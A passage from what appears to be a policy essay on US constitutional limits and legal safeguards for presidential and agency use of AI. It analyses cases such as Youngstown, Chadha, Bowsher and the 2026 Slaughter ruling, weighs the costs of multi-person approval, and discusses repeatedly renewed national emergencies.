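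Federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. An expert could rerun the recorded model to test it for political bias. This would help a plaintiff who can't afford an expert, but in civil cases the parties normally pay for the one the court appoints. For a classified system, the expert would need clearance from the executive branch, which is also the defendant. Congress could have agencies clear a standing panel of experts in advance, so that the agencies couldn't choose the expert after learning what the case was about.

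### Compensation and time to object

A damages claim would help people whom an injunction can't, such as someone who has already spent months in jail. Federal law lets Americans sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights, but Congress has never passed an equivalent law for federal officials. The Supreme Court allowed some lawsuits against federal officials in 1971 but now permits very few, and it again refused to allow more in *Goldey v. Fields* (2025). Officials can also claim immunity if no earlier case made clear that their conduct was illegal, which would often be true of new uses of AI.

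Lawfare proposes research on a right to sue for damages over violations involving government AI. The Privacy Act is a partial model because it guarantees at least $1,000 to people whom an agency harms by intentionally mishandling their records. But they must prove financial loss, which would exclude many victims of a political investigation.

Suppose Congress set damages at $10,000 per plaintiff without requiring such proof. If all 500 opponents in the prosecution example won, the government would owe $5 million. Because taxpayers would pay, that would hardly deter a president, but each lawsuit could force the agency to produce its logs. Making officials pay personally would deter more abuse, but it might frighten honest officials away from useful systems. Limiting personal liability to deliberate violations would reduce that risk.

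People can't claim damages for something they don't know happened. Federal wiretap law addresses this by requiring that the people named in a wiretap order receive notice within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge postpones it. A similar rule could require agencies to tell people when an AI system contributed to a high-stakes action against them, with the deadline for suing starting when the notice arrives. The 99,000 people passed over in the ranking still wouldn't receive notice, but they have the least reason to sue.

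A statute could address the speed of AI-driven actions by delaying when some of them take effect. For example, an account freeze might take effect 72 hours after notice, with an emergency procedure for cases where the money would otherwise disappear. Fraud investigators would want to use that procedure for almost every freeze, so a judge would need to review each use promptly.

Lawfare also asks whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. The gate that checks approvals could accept a judge's digitally signed order and block the actions listed in it. This would work for an order to stop freezing accounts in a particular case. But if the order were to stop discriminating against donors, someone would still have to decide what the system must do differently, and the judge would need the log to check whether the system had made those changes.

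## What the Constitution lets Congress impose on the President

Most of the safeguards described so far would need an act of Congress. A president who doesn't want to obey such a law can argue that Congress had no power to pass it, and a court may agree. Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring agencies to keep AI logs, but probably not one that let a subordinate veto the president's own order.

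### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized this, and five years earlier Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion.

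Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had decided about them. Presidents have the most power when Congress has authorized the action, because they can rely on its powers as well as their own. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, they act in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is hard to predict. They have the least power when they act against Congress's will, and they then win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

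Few statutes now address how a president may use AI, so much of that use falls in the twilight zone or rests on general laws about an agency's work. A law like the one O'Keefe proposes, banning AI in prosecutions unless Congress approves the system, would put a president who ignored it in the weakest position. The president might then look for authorization in another law, such as one granting emergency powers. Declaring an emergency lets a president use powers that Congress delegated in advance, and Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect. An AI statute should therefore state that existing emergency laws don't override it.

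### The president's claim and Congress's reply

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory take this to mean that the president holds all of the executive power.

A president's legal control over the executive branch has never guaranteed practical control. In Goldsmith and Rozenshtein's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein recalls Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein expects AI to change that. If it does, court rulings that expand the president's legal control will have more practical effect.

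Congress's reply rests on Article I, which lets it create federal offices, decide what agencies may spend money on, and make rules for the armed forces. It can't fund the army for more than two years at a time. The tax databases and the AI contracts exist because Congress authorized or paid for them. Defenders of Congress argue that if it can refuse to pay for an AI system, it can also attach conditions when it pays for one. The president's lawyers would answer that Congress can't use spending conditions to take a power the Constitution gives to someone else.

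### Approval by a committee or by Congress's auditor

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents Congress from giving a committee a binding vote on a proposed AI system, even though a committee could review the system faster than both chambers could. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the country. The House then reversed that decision under a law that let either chamber do so, a power known as a legislative veto. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Court later noted in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over 50 years.

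Approval of an AI deployment needs an ordinary statute to have legal force, as O'Keefe proposes. Requiring a committee chair's digital signature before a system could start would be unconstitutional. Congress could still require agencies to submit their plans and wait 60 days before switching a system on, which would give it time to pass a law blocking the plan. But the system could start if Congress did nothing, and the president could veto the law.

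*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits the powers Congress can give its own officers. A 1985 budget law had the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, calculate spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, and the Court held that Congress can't let an officer it can remove carry out the law. GAO may therefore test AI models, audit logs and publish what it finds, but it can't be one of five approvers for an account freeze. *Slaughter* supports the auditing role, since the majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work.

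A log run by GAO is harder to defend. If the gate won't run an order without a receipt from GAO's computer, GAO could stop the government's work by withholding receipts. The design would be easier to defend if the software issued a receipt for every properly formatted order and GAO's staff had no power to refuse one.

### From *Myers* to *Slaughter*

Approvers may hesitate to refuse a president who can dismiss them at will. Congress's usual remedy was to allow dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty.

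The Supreme Court has changed its position on whether Congress can limit the President's power to fire officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired without cause, describing their work as partly legislative and partly judicial. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single head, but the lead opinion suggested that Congress could turn the agency into a commission. A commission was therefore an obvious model for a board that approves high-stakes uses of AI.

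The Court ruled out that model on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, which was not a reason the law allowed. The Court sided with him, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution puts one accountable person in charge, and that people who use the president's power must answer to the president. He also argued that the First Congress had accepted the president's removal power in 1789, when it created the first departments. Roberts counted all the FTC's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. The Court overruled anything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

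Justice Sotomayor replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had been creating agencies like this one for 140 years. She also noted that *Humphrey's Executor* was the only case Jackson had cited in *Youngstown* as an example of a president's power at its weakest. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't limit the president's power to make the kind of dismissal at issue in *Humphrey's Executor*.

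A board that approved prosecutions or account freezes would be using executive power at least as clearly as the FTC does. It probably couldn't claim the Court's exception for the Federal Reserve, which HR Dive reported rests partly on a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy. The Court left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Congress could try to create an AI court on that model, but giving the job to ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure, would be legally safer.

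### Approvers in lower posts

FTC commissioners are principal officers, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Many approvers would be inferior officers, whose work a more senior official supervises, or ordinary civil servants. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress protect inferior officers from removal if the head of a department appointed them. The *Slaughter* majority didn't overrule *Perkins*, but Sotomayor warned that its reasoning could apply to inferior officers and perhaps to the civil service.

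A case about two immigration judges may settle whether Congress can protect an official who approves high-stakes uses of AI from being fired. The Justice Department fired the judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, in February 2025 without giving a reason. In March 2026, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, decided that Congress couldn't protect them. According to Lawfare, the board emphasized that immigration judges exercise independent judgment, that their decisions may become final, and that they work in an area of "significant consequences". All three points would apply to the AI approver too, so on the board's reasoning Congress would have less power to protect approvers whose refusals matter more.

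Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) argue in *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* that the board's test would leave no inferior officer with protection. Members of Congress told the court that *Slaughter* doesn't decide the matter because immigration judges are at most inferior officers (Senator Van Hollen's office, *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*). The full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed in June to hear the case (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026), and argument was due by late December (Ricketts, *Quick Take*, 2026). On 1 December, a federal district court in Washington rejected the Justice Department's claim that it can fire certain judges at will (Raw Story, *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim*,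 2026).

The administration hasn't waited for a final answer. Government Executive (2026) reports that by June it had used its Article II argument to dismiss hundreds of Justice Department workers, including prosecutors from the January 6 cases. Prosecutors like these might be the approvers for the prosecution system in the earlier example.

Even if the immigration judges win, a president may be able to remove an approver's civil service protection by reclassifying the job. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the civil service laws don't protect certain policy-making positions, and that a 2026 rule had added tens of thousands of jobs to that exception. An AI statute would have to keep approvers out of that exception.

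### Military orders

The president is commander in chief, but Congress can limit what the military does. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered it to seize ships sailing from them as well. Captain George Little captured a ship leaving a French port. The Supreme Court made him pay damages, because the president's order couldn't make legal what the statute didn't allow. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court stopped the military trials at Guantánamo Bay because they broke rules Congress had set.

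Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress can't interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Congress could probably still require autonomous weapons to keep logs and have a way to shut them down, but a court might well strike down a law that required a general's consent before the president could order a drone strike in wartime. Congress has more authority over military operations inside the United States, because the Constitution lets it decide when the government may call out the militia to enforce the law. Rozenshtein adds that courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, with *Youngstown* among the exceptions.

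### The designs in order of legal risk

| Design, from safest to most doubtful | Main legal support | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on purchases | Congress controls federal spending | A condition can't take away a power that belongs to the president alone |
| Record-keeping | The Supreme Court upheld a law on Richard Nixon's papers in 1977 | The administration disputes the rules for White House records |
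| Reporting to Congress | Congress needs information to make laws | Executive privilege and military secrecy |
| Judicial warrants | The Fourth Amendment restricts searches | Judges can't choose whom to prosecute |
| Protected approvers inside the executive | *Perkins* allows protection for inferior officers | *Slaughter* may undermine *Perkins* |
| A veto over the president's own order | Congress doesn't have to allow the AI system at all | The Constitution puts one person in charge of the executive |

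Requiring warrants for searches inside the United States has a firm constitutional basis. In 1972, the Supreme Court held without dissent that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even when the president cited national security. The basis is less certain for foreign intelligence, because the appeals court for surveillance cases wrote in 2002 that Congress could not encroach on the president's constitutional power to gather it.

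Prosecution is even harder for Congress to regulate, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court described the executive branch's authority over whom to prosecute as exclusive. Congress could probably require a judge's approval before an AI system searched people's private records, but not before prosecutors charged the people the system recommended charging. A president could also cite the ruling against O'Keefe's ban on unapproved AI in prosecutions. Congress could answer that the ban restricts the use of a tool and leaves prosecutors free to charge anyone they choose.

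Congress could argue that a law applying a 3-of-5 rule even to the president's own orders to an AI system would restrict only the software, because the president could still give those orders to people. This argument gets weaker as AI replaces staff. Once an agency has too few people to do the work without AI, a limit on its AI also limits what the president can do.

The case against such a veto starts with the framers' rejection of this arrangement. After independence, most states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and in *Slaughter* Roberts wrote that the framers deliberately broke with that model when they created the presidency. He quoted Charles Pinckney's warning to the Constitutional Convention that an able council would thwart a president, while a weak one would let him "shelter himself under their sanction". Pinckney's second point is also a practical objection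 to approvers loyal to the president, whose signatures could make an abuse look respectable.

### When a court removes only the safeguard

A court that finds one provision of a law unconstitutional often deletes it and leaves the rest in force. In *Slaughter*, the FTC kept its powers while its members lost their protection from removal. Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take that power back.

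The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose Congress allows the prosecution system on the condition that three officials protected from removal approve each group of cases. If a court later strikes down their protection, the system keeps running and the president can replace all three. Congress can prevent this by writing into the law that permission to use the system ends if a court removes the safeguard, so a president who successfully challenged the safeguard would also lose the system. Courts usually respect such clauses.

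### Checks inside the executive branch

The law professor Neal Katyal, who argued *Hamdan* for the prisoner, proposed another approach in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006). He thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president, so the executive branch needed internal checks. He recommended departments with overlapping responsibilities, mandatory review of one agency's actions by another, job protection for civil servants, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. He was writing mainly about foreign affairs, where the State Department and the Pentagon often see the same problem differently.

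Most of these safeguards could survive *Slaughter*, because they make the president work through several offices but leave the president the final decision. The job protections are the most likely to be struck down. In the prosecution system, the tax agency could control its own data, the Justice Department could run the ranking, and a third agency could compare the people chosen with those passed over. A president who wanted a biased ranking could still order all three to cooperate and dismiss anyone who refused, but more people would know about it.

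Even a legal dismissal can hurt a president politically. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official in the Justice Department fired Cox. The public outcry helped start the impeachment process, and Nixon resigned the following August.

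Congress could require the president to announce an approver's dismissal, and the reason for it, on the same day. After *Slaughter*, a president could challenge the 30 days' advance notice required for inspectors general as a limit on removal, but same-day notice wouldn't delay the dismissal.

Congress could also make permission to use an AI system expire. A fixed end date, such as one year after approval, is legally safest because it applies regardless of whom the president fires. A stronger version would suspend the system for 30 days whenever the president dismissed an approver, so that a loyal replacement couldn't approve it immediately. Defenders would argue that the president could still fire anyone, since the law would suspend only the software. Opponents would argue that the suspension penalizes the president for using a constitutional power, and a court might agree.

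Congress could also borrow from a proposal described in Roberts's opinion. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve a fixed term, unless the president removed him sooner, and need the Senate's consent to be reappointed. An approver appointed on these terms would have a reason to keep the Senate's trust as well as the president's.

The other idea comes from two boards of the 1790s, the Mint Board and the Sinking Fund Commission. Both included the Chief Justice, and the commission also included the vice president. Roberts reasoned that the president could have removed them from the boards but couldn't have fired them from their main jobs. An approver whose main job is protected in this way would have less to lose by refusing. Few people in the executive branch have such a job, though, and a vice president who hopes to be on the ticket again may not feel very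 independent.

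## What divided control costs a legitimate government

A safeguard can be constitutional and still stop an elected government from doing what voters chose it to do. Most orders to government AI will probably be lawful, and the approvals and reviews that catch abusive orders will also slow down lawful ones.

### Hamilton's case for one person in charge

Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* makes the classic argument against dividing executive power. He published it in March 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. He thought good government needed energy, and that this came first of all from putting one person in charge of the executive, because one person can decide faster and keep secrets better than a group.

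Hamilton considered dividing executive power between two equal rulers, like Rome's consuls, or requiring a single ruler to get a council's consent. Multi-party authorization resembles the council. Hamilton admitted that his objections applied less strongly to a council, but he still expected some members to oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it.

He also thought a council would hide who was at fault. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council. When they made a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nomination, so voters couldn't tell whom to punish.

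Hamilton also did not accept that a council would protect liberty. People had suggested councils of six to twelve members, and he thought a clever leader could unite a group that small. A united council would then be more dangerous than one person, whom the public could watch closely. Requiring more signatures does little to solve this problem of common control.

Hamilton's argument for a single executive is much stronger against requiring other officials' approval than against keeping records. To watch one person closely, the public needs to know what that person ordered, and a record of AI activity would help show it. Hamilton was also defending a president whose orders had to pass through clerks and soldiers. A president who directs AI systems may have the same undivided authority without needing those people to carry out orders.

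### Elections and accumulated rules

Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, gave a modern version of the argument in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that presidential control lets the public see who is responsible for what agencies do, and ties those agencies to someone who needs national support. Career staff, interest groups and congressional committees have weaker ties to the national electorate. Kagan argued that the president has a better claim than they do to speak for voters, but she didn't claim that winning an election proves support for every policy.

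Kagan's case for presidential control relies on openness. Clinton issued public directives to agencies and presented the results as his own. Ronald Reagan's White House usually hid its influence, which she thought gave it more freedom to favour narrow interests. A secret standing instruction to an AI system is closer to Reagan's method. People who accept her argument therefore have a good reason to want such instructions recorded and, where possible, published.

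Critics doubt the benefits of presidential control or think Kagan underestimated its risks. Mashaw and Berke used case studies from the Obama and early Trump administrations to question whether such control is as effective or democratic as its supporters believe. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) accepts the benefits but argues that White House staff care about the president's agenda, while only the agency is committed to the law it administers.

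*The Procedure Fetish* (2019), by the law professor Nicholas Bagley, argues that procedures that look reasonable individually can together stop an agency from acting. They use up staff time and give opponents longer to lobby or wait for the next election. Agencies also weaken or abandon useful policies to avoid lawsuits. Bagley would keep some procedure, but he wants lawmakers to weigh each rule's benefits against the efficiency lost. According to the Niskanen Center, liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have since taken up his argument.

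The evidence that procedure paralyses agencies is disputed. Two researchers counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies still issued many of them fairly quickly. Bagley replies that most were routine, and that agencies may be issuing many weak rules in place of a few strong ones. An approval scheme for AI could have the same hidden effect, with approvers consenting to nearly everything because officials had stopped proposing anything ambitious.

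### Madison's reply

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that a government must be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. Elections are the main way to do this, but he thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted each branch to have both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the others.

Madison only partly answers Hamilton, because Madison wrote mostly about the three branches and worried that the executive might be too weak to resist the legislature. But he also noted that governments arrange lesser offices so that each can check another, which is closer to what an approver does.

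His argument supports the claim that friction protects liberty, but friction slows good and bad actions alike. It helps when a wrong action would do more harm than a delayed right one, but it prolongs an abuse that has already started. If a benefits system is wrongly cutting people off, requiring three signatures to change its instructions keeps them without money for longer. Stopping a government AI system should therefore need fewer approvals than starting it. Lawfare's research agenda leaves open when friction from human decisions is essential to liberty, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

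### Delay and blocked orders

Delay comes mainly from requiring consent before each action. At OIRA, the White House office that reviews major regulations, a small group can hold up a large government. Bagley reports that about four dozen employees review between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. They are supposed to finish each review within 90 or 120 days, but a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency wrote that some rules had been at the office for years. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, says that seemingly needless delay usually reflects a need for more discussion.

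Delays can grow suddenly when approvers are nearly at capacity. Suppose a panel can decide an average of 20 requests a day, with random variation in when requests arrive and how long each one takes. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision as 1/(20 − r) days, where r is the average number of requests arriving each day. The average is a tenth of a day at 10 requests a day, one day at 19, and ten days at 19.9. An AI system that produces more requests could therefore cause long delays even if nobody changes the approval rule.

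Wrongly blocked orders come mainly from high thresholds and broad vetoes. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, according to research that Bagley cites. Many of the agencies that lost had presumably broken the law, so this figure doesn't measure how often actions are wrongly blocked.

Suppose officials submit 10,000 orders, ten of them abusive. With the approval rates assumed earlier for independent approvers, a 3-of-5 rule would stop about nine of the ten, along with roughly 90 lawful orders. This is better than requiring no approval if the average abuse does more than about ten times as much harm as blocking a lawful order. A mass prosecution of political opponents would easily exceed that threshold, but a badly worded benefits letter wouldn't. Requiring all five signatures would stop nearly every abuse but also about 4,100 lawful orders, so the average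 abuse would have to do about 400 times as much harm as blocking a lawful order to justify the rule.

Officials could correct and resubmit many of the blocked orders, which would turn some of this cost into delay.

### Blame and capture

Collective approval spreads blame, especially if the signature scheme hides who consented. Hamilton's evidence for this was one state's appointments. Having a single approver can also obscure who is responsible. In the humanities grants case, the acting chairman's name was on letters that other people had decided to send. A log can record who proposed an order, how each approver voted and a sentence of reasons. The directing official would remain responsible for the order, and each approver for consenting to it. Even with a log, voters couldn't remove a civil servant who blocked a policy they wanted.

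An unelected group could also capture the approvers and use them against the government. The risk is greatest with a small, fixed panel that can refuse an order for any reason. The best evidence comes from lobbying over regulations. Bagley cites a study of the Volcker Rule, which limits risky trading by banks. The study found that 93% of contacts with federal agencies before they issued the rule came from financial institutions and their representatives. At the Environmental Protection Agency, industry had 170 times as many contacts as public interest groups before the agency published its proposals. These figures don't show that industry controlled the agencies, but approvers who decided on fraud investigations of large companies could expect similar attention.

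Drawing each panel at random from a larger pool would make it harder for a small group to block orders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a group that controls three seats on a fixed panel can block every order. If the five approvers are instead drawn from a pool of 15 in which the group controls three people, all three will be on the panel only about 2% of the time. The statute should also limit approvers to checking whether an order is lawful and does what the request describes. Letting them refuse a policy because they thought it unwise would make them the council that Hamilton feared.

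### Leaks, money and foreign rivals

Each additional person who reads an order increases the risk that it will leak. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the risk is about 5% with five readers and 33% with forty. The 1% is invented, and there is little public evidence on how often approvers leak. Some leaks would also expose abuses. An agency can reduce the risk by showing approvers only the cases they must decide.

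Most of the money would go to staff. On the earlier assumptions, storing the whole government's AI logs would cost about $2 million a year. Paying 209 people $200,000 each to check every alert from one large system would cost about $42 million. Two or three people reading only the high-stakes alerts would cost at most $600,000.

Public access also burdens the government, and it may not mainly serve the public. Bagley cites research showing that businesses use the Freedom of Information Act far more than news outlets do, often to learn about competitors.

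A country that reviews its AI systems carefully may adopt them more slowly than its rivals. China's 2017 plan for AI set a goal of global leadership by 2030. Forethought takes the risk of falling behind seriously: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." The risk is greatest if Congress must approve whole systems. O'Keefe, who proposed this, accepts that it could damage the government's capacity to act if it covered too much.

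Some evidence suggests that moderate rules don't prevent agencies from adopting AI. Rozenshtein said in October 2025 that federal uses of generative AI had increased ninefold in a year. The White House already had rules on agencies' use of AI during that time. But those rules are much less demanding than requiring a vote in Congress, and the increase may partly reflect a low starting point.

Rivalry with China is also a much stronger argument for speed in some government tasks than in others. A slow response to a Chinese cyberattack could help China, but a week's delay in opening a subsidy fraud case would not. Rozenshtein warns that competition with China could become a permanent emergency that officials use to justify haste everywhere.

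### Three tasks at different speeds

Suppose a government uses AI to answer cyberattacks, open investigations and run a benefits system.

| | Answering a cyberattack | Opening an investigation | Changing a benefits system's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Days | Weeks |
| Several approvers | For the response rules, in advance | For each group of cases | For each significant change |
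| A judge | Too slow for each response | For searches of private records | Only if someone sues |
| Congress | Sets limits on counterattacks | Sets the permitted uses | Sets who is eligible for benefits |
| Activity record | Automatic and sealed | Automatic and sealed while the case is open | Automatic, with the instructions published |
| Later review | Within a day | Compares people chosen with those passed over | Follows a trial on a small group |

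Federal cybersecurity systems block more than a billion suspicious connections a year, according to Rozenshtein. That is more than 30 every second, so people can't approve each one, but they can approve rules in advance for which connections the system may block. Blocking a connection is usually easy to undo, but wiping a foreign computer isn't, and the computer may belong to a hospital whose network the attacker has taken over. A counterattack should need a person's consent unless approvers have already authorized that particular response for a short period.

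Requiring three of five approvers to sign may take too long in an emergency. If each approver has a 60% chance of answering an urgent call within five minutes, at least three will answer in time in 68% of emergencies, and at least one will in 99%. For urgent actions, requiring one approver from outside the directing official's office would keep some independence with much less delay.

An investigation can usually wait two or three days. The main danger is that a suspect will destroy evidence in the meantime. The system could order a bank to preserve its records immediately but not read them until the approvers or a judge consented. If they refused, the bank could return to its normal practice, and the government would have learned nothing from the records. Having few approvers would reduce the chance that someone warned the suspect.

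Changing a benefits system's instructions is slow anyway, because staff have to test the change. Suppose two million people receive a benefit, and a new instruction wrongly stops payments to 1% of them. If the agency applied it to everyone at once, 20,000 people would lose money. Trying it first on a random 1% of recipients would reduce that number to about 200 and let the agency fix the mistake before going further.

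An elected government may lawfully want stricter checks on claims. Approvers should confirm that the instruction matches the statute and the government's announced policy, then decide within, say, ten working days. If they miss that deadline, a trial of the checks could go ahead because the agency can reverse it, but an irreversible action should be treated as refused.

### Cheaper forms of control

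Approving a rule in advance takes much less work than approving every action under it. One decision could cover 1,000 payment checks, but a vague rule returns most of the power to the directing official, as Section 702 did for the intelligence agencies. An advance rule for AI would therefore need the same kind of limits as a judge's broad approval, and software can check those limits.

Review after the fact adds no delay. It works best when somebody can still undo the action and the reviewer can examine enough cases. It works badly for a drone strike, because a reviewer who finds a mistake can only prevent future ones.

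An agency could act quickly and still require approval by making urgent actions provisional. For example, the system might freeze a bank account at once, but the freeze would end after 48 hours unless an approver confirmed it. The directing official then has a reason to seek approval promptly, and someone doesn't lose access to their money indefinitely because an overworked approver hasn't responded.

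Lighter rules for reversible actions need a careful definition of "reversible". A two-day freeze may inconvenience a large company, but a small one could miss its payroll and lose staff. A benefits agency that repays a family three months later can't undo an eviction. The test should be whether the person or company affected can recover, which depends on how long the action lasts and how much money they have.

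### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

An emergency procedure lets an official act first and get the missing approval later. This makes strict rules more practical, but officials may start using the exception for ordinary work. That can happen even when the law includes an expiry date, as it has with national emergencies in the United States.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 legal provisions that a president can use simply by declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Each emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary and sends it to Congress, according to a message in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). That message renewed an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015.

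Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after Iranians took American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a renewal in November 2025, 46 years after the declaration. In January 2026 President Trump extended five emergencies with a single notice, according to AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026).

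The number of national emergencies in effect has also grown, from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) to around 40 in January 2025, by Little's count.

These numbers somewhat overstate the abuse. Many of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or criminals, and Congress may be content to let them continue. Diamond therefore counted only emergency orders that don't rely on the main sanctions law. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many such orders as any of his predecessors did in four or eight years. In one, he declared an energy emergency in January 2025. He extended it a year later without further explanation, even though his administration was obstructing wind power.

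A declared emergency can continue after a court strikes down the measures taken under it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The next month he renewed the emergency he had declared in April 2025 to support them, according to the House proceedings on congress.wiki.

Congress originally planned to end emergencies by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. It lost that power when the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes, so it now usually needs enough votes to override the president. *State of Emergency*, an article in the conservative outlet Liberty Nation, cites a congressional report that found lawmakers had considered 16 resolutions to end emergencies. They acted on 13, and only one became law.

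The expiry date on emergency powers has done little because the official who benefits from the emergency can extend it alone. For government AI, an extension should require someone else's consent. In a cyberattack, the directing official and one on-call approver could authorize an emergency response for 24 hours. A full panel could extend it to seven days, after which the official would need ordinary approval. In a long war, the panel could approve standing rules for the responses the military still needed.

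If an official declares a new emergency based on the same facts as an earlier one, the procedure should also treat it as an extension. An emergency declared in 2000 to protect Russian property connected with nuclear fuel expired, but the Brennan Center's list shows that a new declaration in 2012 protected the same property. Without this rule, an official could let an AI emergency expire and declare an identical one the next day.

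When the time runs out, the gate should automatically withdraw the additional tools and data access. Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack that ends within 48 hours while the surveillance built to respond to it continues. Investigators would still need the log, but the system would no longer need access to everyone's bank transactions.

Agencies should also publish how often they use the emergency route. British ministers used an emergency route for about a fifth of hacking warrants in 2024, which could mean many cases were urgent or the ordinary route was too slow. If an agency's share rose above, say, 5%, an inspector general could examine a sample to find out which. If most cases were urgent, the agency might need better rules approved in advance. If officials were avoiding a queue, it would need more approvers.
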